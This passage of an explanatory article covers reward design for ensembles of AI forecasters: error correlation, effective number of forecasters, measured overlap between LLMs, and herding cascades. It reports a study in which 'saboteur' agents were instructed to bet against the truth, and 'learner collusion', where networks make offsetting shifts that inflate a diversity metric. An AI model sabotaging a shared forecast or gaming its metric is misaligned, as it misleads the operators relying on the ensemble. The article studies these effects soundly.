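# Designing Rewards for Ensembles of AI Forecasters So They Stay Independent

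## How averaging forecasts cancels errors, and when it does not

An ensemble is a group of forecasters whose forecasts are combined into one. The members are now often large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. For example, an operator might ask several models, or one model several times, how likely a company is to announce a share listing before July, then take the mean of the answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual approach in forecasting tournaments is to use an off-the-shelf model, search for relevant evidence, and merge several forecasts into a single probability.

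Averaging forecasts helps when some members' forecasts are too high and others are too low, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't remove an error that every member shares. Members can share errors because their models are similar or because they see each other's forecasts before settling on their own. The reward each member receives once the outcome is known can make shared errors more or less likely. The design problem is to find a reward that keeps members accurate without leading them to make the same errors.

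### What it means to reward a model

Human forecasters can be motivated by money or reputation, but for a language model "reward" refers to several different mechanisms. Evidence about one of these mechanisms does not apply to the others.

The most literal kind of reward is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores each forecast after the event and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring forecasts become more likely. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents on live questions, sets the reward at minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). An answer that is not a valid probability earns −1, the lowest possible reward. The main experiments in *AlphaBet* (2026) also use the Brier score, together with a reward for correct formatting.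 The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with proper scoring rules and improved its Brier score by 27 per cent.

A reward can also exist only as words in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts on four models and 100 questions. The prompts included a promise of a $100 tip for a perfect forecast, a notice that the forecast would receive a Brier score, and a plea that the forecast mattered to the user personally and professionally. None of these three made a significant difference to accuracy, and the small estimated differences (up to 0.006 in Brier score) were for the worse. The tip, however, shrank by $2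 for every percentage point away from certainty and reached zero at 50 per cent, so a forecaster who wanted the money had reason to exaggerate its confidence. Forecasts under that prompt were on average 16.0 points away from 50 per cent, compared with 13.4 under the plain prompt. But a request to reason step by step, with no incentive, moved them further still, so this is weak evidence that the models were responding to the tip.

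Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, repeated the exercise with 23 newer models and eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and solving Sudoku grids. Verbal offers of pay had no detectable effect. However, none of the tasks was a forecast, and the models already solved four of them at least 90 per cent of the time, so extra effort could have improved those results only slightly. Stakes in a prompt may still help measure a model's confidence, even if they do not motivate it. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, the size of a model's fictional bet served as a numerical measure of its confidence.

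Finally, payment or influence can go to whoever runs the model, who may respond by changing the prompt, retraining the model, or switching to another. Influence can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which AI agents buy shares in the answers to questions. Each agent starts with $100 and keeps its wealth from one question to the next, so accurate agents build up larger budgets and move the price more, even though the models themselves do not change.

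Most theory about incentives assumes that forecasters act to raise their expected reward. This is reasonable for a paid operator, and for a model after enough training on the reward. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't hold when the stake exists only in a prompt.

### The gain from disagreement

For squared error there is an exact account of what averaging achieves, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for groups of neural networks. Write p for a member's forecast, m for the mean of all the forecasts and y for the outcome. Then

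(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

The left side is the error of the combined forecast. The first term on the right is the average error of the members, and the second is the diversity term, the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from their mean. To prove this, we split p − y into (p − m) + (m − y), square it, and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

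Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The combined forecast is 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0625. Each forecast lies 0.15 from the mean, so the diversity term is 0.15², or 0.0225, which equals the difference between 0.085 and 0.0625. If the event does not happen, the models' squared errors average 0.585 and the combined forecast's is 0.5625, so the difference is still 0.0225. The diversity term does not depend on the outcome, so an operator can compute it before the outcome is known.

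The gain from averaging is measured against the average member, not the best one. When the event happened, the model that had given it 0.9 did far better than the average forecast. Averaging identical forecasts gains nothing because, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the identity to a broad family of losses, provided that the forecasts are combined by the method that matches the loss. For the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, that method is a normalised geometric mean. A plain average of the probabilities still does no worse under this score than its members do on average, but the size of the gain then depends on the outcome.

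### Correlated errors and the effective number

The diversity term describes a given set of forecasts. Predicting what a larger or different ensemble would gain requires knowing how strongly the members' errors are correlated across questions.

Suppose that N forecasters make errors that average zero and have the same variance s², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s². Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the average:

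s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Fully independent forecasters, n of them, would have an error variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, the number of independent ones that would do as well as the correlated ones at hand:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where the same correction applies to people interviewed in clusters. Ten forecasters with r = 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and ten with r = 0.4 to about 2.2. Both correlations are close to values that Begin and colleagues measured in language models. Averaging the ten forecasts removes 27 per cent of the typical member's squared error in the first case and 54 per cent in the second, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were independent.

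Adding more members soon helps very little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of language models that act as judges, points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/r when the correlation r is positive. At r = 0.7 the ceiling is 1.43, and ten forecasters already reach 1.37. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents equal correlation with one random factor common to all the models and separate noise for each, which helps explain the ceiling. Averaging shrinks the separate noise towards zero but leaves the common factor at full strength. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had worked out such limits for human and other sources in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found the upper bounds "remarkably low".

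The ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had about 34 per cent less error than a simple baseline. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that the improvement would have been 97 per cent if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. That figure seems too high, because it appears to come from dividing the typical absolute error by the number of models, 28. Absolute error shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, which would give an improvement of something over 80 per cent. Both figures are still far above 34 per cent. Some of the gap is probably due to bias, since averaging does not cancel an error that every model makes in the same direction.

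Real ensembles also depart from the formula because their members differ, so a forecaster's value to the group can differ from its own accuracy. Aitchison and colleagues divided five forecasts per question among five models and scored all 101 permitted divisions on 113 questions. The best division used four models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts closely resembled each other, lowered the score by less than 0.1. Because the study had so few questions and no confidence intervals, the ranking of these losses is more reliable than their sizes.

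### Built alike, or copied

Forecast errors can be highly correlated for two reasons, and the effective number is the same either way. Models may share errors because they were built with overlapping training text, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning, an overlap that exists before any model sees another's forecast. Forecasters may also herd, meaning they move their forecasts towards those of others. Begin and colleagues note that earlier research on markets and crowds was mostly about herding. In their own experiments, they trace much of the correlation to how developers train the models.

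Copying and shared misconceptions need different remedies. Hiding the models' forecasts from one another prevents copying but does not correct a misconception that all the models absorbed in training. Using models from different developers reduces shared misconceptions, but the models can still copy each other. Copying also loses information, because a forecaster that replaces its own judgement with another's leaves out whatever it alone knew. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reviews research finding that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

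### Diversity is a means

Rewarding disagreement alone can make an ensemble less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", but only provided that the individual errors do not grow. Suppose we add independent random noise of variance v to each of N forecasts. On average, the members' error rises by v and the diversity term by v(N − 1)/N, so the combined error rises by v/N.

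With real models, reducing error correlation can also reduce accuracy. Begin and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.5 cut the error correlation from 0.65 to 0.21 and more than doubled the effective number of forecasters, from about 1.5 to 3.4. It also cut accuracy on two-option questions from 69.5 to 61.9 per cent. Comparing the two effective numbers is useful only if accuracy has held up, because the 3.4 refers to less accurate forecasters. In an image recognition example from Wood and colleagues, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but did worse because its members were so much weaker. For this reason, they advise against maximising diversity.

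Diversity can rise without changing the combined forecast. If the two forecasts above move from 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 1.0, the mean is still 0.75, but the diversity term rises from 0.0225 to 0.0625. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found neural networks making offsetting shifts of this kind and called this "learner collusion". Diversity can also fall without changing the combined forecast. If both models move to 0.75, the diversity term falls to zero and the mean stays the same.

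### Ten forecasters with private readings

A small example combines these quantities and is simple enough to test different rewards on. Ten forecasters estimate a number, T, instead of a probability. They all know that T is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecaster privately observes T plus noise of variance 1, with the noise independent across forecasters. Each then reports w times its reading, where w is between 0 and 1 and is the same for all ten.

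The mean of 0 is shared information, and the reading is private. A forecaster with w = 1 reports its reading in full, and one with w = 0 reports the mean of 0. Values of w in between pull the reported reading towards 0.

A member's error is its report minus T, which comes to −(1 − w)T + w × noise. Since T and the noise are independent, the expected squared error of a member is

(1 − w)² + w²

Averaging the ten reports leaves the part with T alone and divides the variance of the noise by ten, so the combined error is

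(1 − w)² + w²/10

The difference, 0.9w², is the expected diversity term. Two members' errors have only the part with T in common. Their covariance is therefore (1 − w)², and dividing by the variance of a member's error gives the error correlation:

(1 − w)² / ((1 − w)² + w²)

Three values of w, chosen only for illustration, give the following.

| w | Member error | Diversity term | Combined error | Error correlation | Effective number |
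|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.144 | 0.376 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.576 | 0.104 | 0.06 | 6.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 10 |

The members are most accurate in the first row, where their average is least accurate. None of them has seen another's report, and their errors correlate at 0.69 only because all ten lean towards the same zero. Part of the problem is the use of a plain average, since anyone who knew that all ten had used 0.4 could divide the average by 0.4 and bring the error back down to 0.1. An operator who does not know how far each forecaster leaned towards the shared information cannot make that correction.

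## How much language models' errors overlap before they communicate

Language models' errors can overlap before any model has seen another's forecast, and every reward scheme has to start from that overlap. Researchers have measured it on exam questions, numerical estimates, real events and share prices, and their figures range from about 0.4 to almost 1. The figures vary partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because the researchers counted different things as overlap.

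### Wrong in the same way

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It covered 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, it considered only the questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right. The two models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13 per cent if models chose among the wrong options at random. On Helm they matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at random.

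More accurate models had more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, the predicted agreement rate is 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only 0.02. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy added 0.05, somewhat less than a shared base architecture (0.08) or a shared developer (0.07). Some of the overlap has no known explanation. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly reported a connection between them.

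Greater overlap between better models' errors does not necessarily mean that the models think more alike. A weak model also fails on easy questions, where its wrong answers may be scattered, while a strong model fails mostly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. A baseline that accounts for a question's difficulty can give a different answer from one that treats all wrong options as equally attractive. But *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar relationship in financial decisions, where a pair's average capability predicted how strongly its errors correlated. That result rests on only 21 pairs, and the same models recur across them.

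Whatever their cause, shared errors reduce what an operator gains by combining models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

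### Ten copies of one model

An operator who asks one model ten times gets even less variety. Begin and colleagues tested this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer. In simulated markets of ten agents, the errors of honest agents correlated at 0.70, so ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

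Those agents could see the current market price before they bet, so the 0.70 may include some herding. But herding can't be the main cause, because when Begin and colleagues ran agents separately, copies of the same model still correlated at 0.68 on average across four model families. Llama was lowest at 0.59 and Mistral highest at 0.83.

Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right on 67.6, 68.0, 66.0 and 69.6 per cent of questions, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent working alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't evidence that the markets did worse than one agent. The effective number of forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 throughout.

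The study's title names preference optimization as the cause. In this stage of training, a developer shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues tested this by comparing published versions of the same models from before and after that stage. The earlier versions had learned only by imitating example answers.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
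|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The rise is large in all three cases. The Princeton figure is the least informative because that model started close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated.

These are correlations between copies of one model, so they measure how consistently the model fails on the same questions. If a model has probability w of getting a given question wrong and its copies answer independently, the correlation of their errors across questions is the variance of w divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of w. For a model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the correlation is 1 if it always fails on the same questions and never on the others, and 0 if it has a 30 per cent chance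 of failing on every question. The table therefore shows that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself, but not that it makes models from different developers more alike, since Begin and colleagues did not compare different families before and after that stage. The more consistent models were also more accurate, by ten percentage points for the larger Tulu model, and an operator would probably not want to give that up for a lower correlation.

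These results all come from two-option questions and models of at most 70 billion parameters. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the overlap, because it was built from questions that many people answer incorrectly, and much training text therefore contains the same errors.

A much larger experiment with numerical answers found even more repetition. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Across questions, the errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and at 0.59 if they came from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error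 by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the answers had scattered around the truth on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also separated each model's average error on a question from the scatter around it. Once they removed the average error, the remaining errors of two copies of the same model were essentially uncorrelated. The copies were therefore drawing independent samples, but from a distribution centred on the wrong number. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this shared tendency accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in a typical model's average errors.

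### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts, unlike exam answers, concern events that could go either way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but not each other's answers. Their errors (stated probability minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

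With an error correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives the figure as 1.3, but that is the upper limit for any number of models at this correlation. Spiro also compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is doubtful unless the human figures also come from yes-or-no events.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake, because the event's outcome enters every forecaster's error. Suppose two people each give a probability of 0.5 to a hundred fair coin tosses. Neither has made a mistake, but their errors are both +0.5 or both −0.5 on every toss, so the correlation is 1. Spiro's data allow a rough correction for this. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so the unforeseeable part of the outcomes probably contributed no more than that to the models' errors. Those errors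 had a variance of about 0.16 and a covariance of about 0.125, and subtracting 0.084 from both leaves a correlation of about 0.5. The uncorrected correlation of 0.77 is still the right number for predicting how much an ensemble gains, because averaging cannot cancel the unforeseeable part. The corrected correlation describes only the errors that a better forecaster could have avoided.

In the other two studies, Spiro tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. One followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would later give (a correlation of 0.20), but they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro controlled for that, the models' forecasts had no significant additional influence. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated,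 so this result is weak evidence against such an influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a few people copying a chatbot would hardly move the site's median.

The last study compared errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the probability of events in much the same areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. With five areas and only 60 questions in the later period, the change could easily be due to chance. The earlier correlation is only borderline significant (p = 0.053), but it fits with models absorbing some of their biases from human writing.

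The models in that study are now old, and the best of them had a Brier score nearly twice the crowd's. By July 2026 the best AI systems had closed the accuracy gap, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which ranks several as statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system uses an ensemble of models.

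Higher accuracy has not obviously made the models more independent. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, up to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and two older Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The squared errors of two models correlated at 0.42 on average for events that resolved by the end of 2024, and at 0.62 for events from mid-2025 onwards. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to models making the same cautious forecasts once they can no longer remember the answers. If so, tests on old questions understate how much models' errors overlap on future events. However, Sonnet 4.6 may have known some of the later outcomes too, because its training cutoff is January 2026.

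The highest figure comes from share trading. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026, asking each model separately. All three models made calls that Zhang could score on 177 occasions, and their errors on those occasions correlated at 0.96. The majority vote was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about the same as a single model. A majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

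Nearly all of these joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy, and three models that give the same advice must be right or wrong together. The figure therefore reflects a shared preference for buying more than a shared view of particular companies. It also leaves out days when any of the models made no call. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5 per cent of all its calls, but rarely when the other two models also made a call. The stocks were mostly in technology and the 20-trading-day scoring periods overlapped, so the 177 calls provide much less evidence than 177 independent events would.

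### What mixing models, roles and temperatures gains

Asking models from different families reduces the overlap. In Begin and colleagues' separate runs, the error correlation was 0.40 between model families, compared with 0.68 within them. Combining Llama with Qwen raised the effective number of forecasters from about 1.4 to 2.3.

Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic, Bayesian and domain expert, achieved nearly as much. It lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2 per cent with roles and 70.4 per cent without, a difference well within the margin of error. Spreading the copies over sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8 lowered the correlation to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Raising every copy's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy by about two percentage points. Even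 at the higher temperature, ten copies were equivalent to only 1.7 independent forecasters.

A low correlation is useful only if the members are trying to be right. Begin and colleagues also ran markets in which some agents, the saboteurs, had instructions to work out the truth and bet against it. Their errors correlated at −0.33 with those of honest agents, which in theory is better than independence, but a market with five of each was right only 59.2 per cent of the time. Markets were more accurate than debates when there were many saboteurs. With nine saboteurs and one honest agent, the market was right on 59.6 per cent of questions and the debate on 44.0 per cent. With one saboteur and nine honest agents, the debate did better, by 74.0 to 67.6 per cent. Saboteurs did less damage when a program stopped them from betting against a strong consensus. With eight saboteurs, a limit at a price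 of 0.65 for the true answer raised accuracy from 55.2 to 77.2 per cent. That gain is probably an upper bound, because the agents were nearly always 90 to 100 per cent confident and so bet heavily.

Mixing models improved numerical estimates compared with the typical member but not with the best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored all 4,928 ways of filling five places with between two and five of their models. The median mixture had 6.3 per cent less error than teams made up of just one of its members, about four times the gain from asking one model five times. No mixture was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error and was nearly unrelated to how correlated the members were with each other. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made the answers more than four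 times as spread out but changed the team's error by about 1 per cent at most.

The forecasting experiment by Aitchison and colleagues only seems to contradict this. Grok 4 ranked third alone but was the hardest member to replace, because its forecasts were unlike those of the other leading models. The five models' solo scores were within a few points of each other, so differences in accuracy could not outweigh differences in what the models got wrong. The best combination of five forecasts took two from a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained on other forecasting questions, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of them alone, while mixing in the trained gpt-oss-120b gained about 2.7.

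All five models followed the same research procedure, with the evidence collected in advance, so the variety probably came from how they interpreted the evidence rather than what they found. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best division and to measure its score, which tends to inflate that score. They also measured variety by the distance between forecasts, not by the correlation of errors, and two forecasts can be far apart because one of them is bad.

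Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, avoided the first problem by learning from one set of questions and testing on another. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for questions from the play-money market Manifold. A logistic regression used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, it had a lower Brier score than any single model or simple averages of all 15. The test set is small, but the result suggests that the models' errors differ enough for a record of past performance to be useful, even when a simple average doesn't make use of those differences.

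### What a reward can change

Suppose that every model in an ensemble gives a probability of 0.8 to a type of event that happens 60 per cent of the time. Under a strictly proper score, reporting 0.8 maximises each model's expected score given its beliefs, so the combined forecast is also 0.8. Its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than that of a forecast of 0.6, however many models take part. A bonus for disagreement could spread the forecasts apart without changing their average. To correct the error, the models would all have to lower their forecasts, but nothing in their beliefs gives them a reason to. A reward applied when the models answer cannot remove an error they all share, unless it leads someone to look for new evidence or change a model before the forecast is due.

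An operator with a record of past outcomes can correct some shared errors without any reward. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which an operator could subtract from their forecasts. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction of this kind for each of their models on questions with known answers and applied it to the rest. It removed the model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, but not the errors specific to each question, which were much larger.

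Rewards in training can have a larger effect because they change how a model arrives at its forecasts. The specially trained model in Aitchison and colleagues' ensemble is encouraging. It earned two of the five places, and its forecasts differed from those of most other models. However, the researchers did not test gpt-oss-120b without the extra training, so its forecasts may already have been different. Training can also make models more alike, as the preference-trained models show. The same may well happen if several developers train on the same questions with the same reward, though none of these studies tested that.

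The other possibility is to reward variety when choosing members. Paying operators according to how much worse the ensemble does without their model would have favoured Grok 4 over GPT-5, but such a payment needs many resolved questions before it is reliable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that doesn't need any. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts had in common, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for having less in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable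 groups. Some of that improvement came from giving no answer when no three members agreed, which a forecaster who must state a probability can't do.

A reward at any stage has to depend on what actually happened. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. An operator who used such a grader on unresolved questions would reward forecasters for making the same mistakes as the grader.

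## What happens when forecasters see each other's forecasts

Language models share many errors before they communicate. Their errors can become more alike once they see each other's forecasts, even when every forecaster is sensibly trying to be right. Two papers from 1992 explained why: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Both are about people who face the same choice one after another and can see what earlier people chose.

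### How a cascade starts

Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Forecasters take turns announcing "yes" or "no", and each earns a reward only if it is right. Each has one private signal that matches the outcome 70 per cent of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but not the signals behind them. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) set out a model of this kind in *Steering the Herd* and assume that a forecaster follows its own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced.

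The first forecaster announces its own signal. Suppose it says "yes". If the second forecaster also has a "yes" signal, it says "yes" too. If it has a "no" signal, the two signals cancel out, and it breaks the tie by following its own and saying "no". Either way, the second forecaster's announcement reveals its signal.

Now suppose both have said "yes". A "yes" signal multiplies the odds of the event by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a "no" signal divides them by the same amount. Before using its own signal, the third forecaster puts the odds at 49 to 9, a probability of 84 per cent. If its own signal is "no", the probability falls only to 70 per cent, so "yes" is still the better answer.

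| First two announcements | Third forecaster's signal | Its probability of "yes" | Its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Yes | 93% | Yes |
| Yes, yes | No | 70% | Yes |
| One of each | Yes | 70% | Yes |
| One of each | No | 30% | No |

After two "yes" announcements, the third forecaster says "yes" whatever its signal is. The fourth can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third and also says "yes" whatever its own signal is. Every later forecaster does the same, which is called a cascade. A hundred "yes" announcements in a row may contain only two signals' worth of evidence. In general, a forecaster's announcement reveals its signal only while the forecasters' shared probability is between 1 − q and q, where q is the signal's accuracy. Here that range is 30 to 70 per cent.

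When the first two forecasters in this model agree, the third is right 84 per cent of the time if it copies them, compared with 70 per cent if it follows its own signal. But a copied forecast gives no new information to later forecasters or to whoever combines the answers. The first two signals are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two forecasters start again from even odds. A cascade is therefore wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16 per cent of the time, however many forecasters take part. If forecasters had announced their own signals without hearing anyone else, a majority vote would have been right 90 per cent of the time with nine forecasters and 98 per cent of the time with 25. Rewards for accuracy alone do not prevent cascades, though a bonus for being right when others are wrong might.

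Cascades are also easy to break. If an operator publishes one later forecaster's "no" signal, the shared probability falls from 84 to 70 per cent, and the next forecaster has a reason to use its own signal again. Better private evidence also breaks a cascade, because a forecaster whose signal is right 90 per cent of the time would follow it even after two opposing announcements.

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024), agents using the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B each read some text, reduce it to a yes-or-no observation about hate speech, and act after seeing earlier agents' actions. Cascades appeared, but a Bayesian decision rule seems to have chosen the actions, so this illustrates the theory more than it tests how language models behave by themselves.

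### What a stated probability preserves

The cascade depends on forecasters giving only yes-or-no answers. If the third forecaster reports its probability instead, it says 93 per cent after a "yes" signal and 70 per cent after a "no" signal, so the fourth can infer which signal it received. As long as everyone knows how reliable the signals are and reports exact probabilities, the last forecast reflects every signal.

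A plain average of those forecasts is worse because it counts the early signals several times. If the signals are "yes", "no" and "no", the three forecasters state 70, 50 and 30 per cent in turn. The average is 50 per cent, but the three signals together imply 30 per cent, which is the last forecast.

If the three had forecast without hearing each other, they would have said 70, 30 and 30 per cent. The average, 43 per cent, is also wrong, this time because it gives too little weight to independent evidence. When private signals are independent given the outcome, the right way to combine such forecasts is

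combined odds = shared odds × product of (each member's odds / shared odds)

The shared odds are the odds implied by what every member knows. Dividing by them keeps the formula from counting the shared information once per member. In this example the shared odds are 1, so the formula gives 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7, a probability of 30 per cent.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested this formula on language models. Three agents each received a private sensor reading about a machine and the result of a shared inspection. Each sensor reading was right 70 per cent of the time. For both Qwen models tested, the formula gave the exact probability implied by all the evidence for each of the 32 possible combinations of observations.

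Sharing probabilities can still leave out important information when facts are informative only in combination. Suppose one agent is told which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another is told which one arrived. Each gives a 50 per cent chance that they match, whichever connector it was told about, so exchanging probabilities doesn't help, but exchanging the connector types gives the answer. Chu and Shen ran a test of this kind that also covered features such as capacity and temperature. Combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing the specifications to a single model gave it in all 60.

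### Herding from a wish to match others

Forecasters may also herd because they gain something by agreeing, such as safety from blame. In a cascade, by contrast, nobody cares about agreement and the forecasters only learn from each other. Forecasters who gain by agreeing can herd without seeing each other's forecasts, by guessing what the others will say.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* models experts who want their forecasts to be similar as well as accurate. Each expert reports a full probability distribution for a quantity such as inflation. In the only equilibrium, the experts centre their distributions too close together and make them too wide. The paper estimates that experts in surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia devote about 19 per cent of their effort, on average, to making similar forecasts. This share rose from 1999 to 2007, fell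 sharply during the financial crisis, and then rose again until 2019.

The ten forecasters with private readings of a number T, introduced earlier, show why a modest wish to agree can be costly. Suppose each of them minimises a weighted sum of two squared distances: its distance from T, with weight 1 − h, and its distance from the mean of the others' reports, with weight h. A forecaster's best guess of T is half its reading. If the others report w times their readings, its best guess of their mean report is w/2 times its own reading. Its best report is the weighted average of these two guesses, so in equilibrium

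w = (1 − h)/2 + hw/2, which gives w = (1 − h)/(2 − h)

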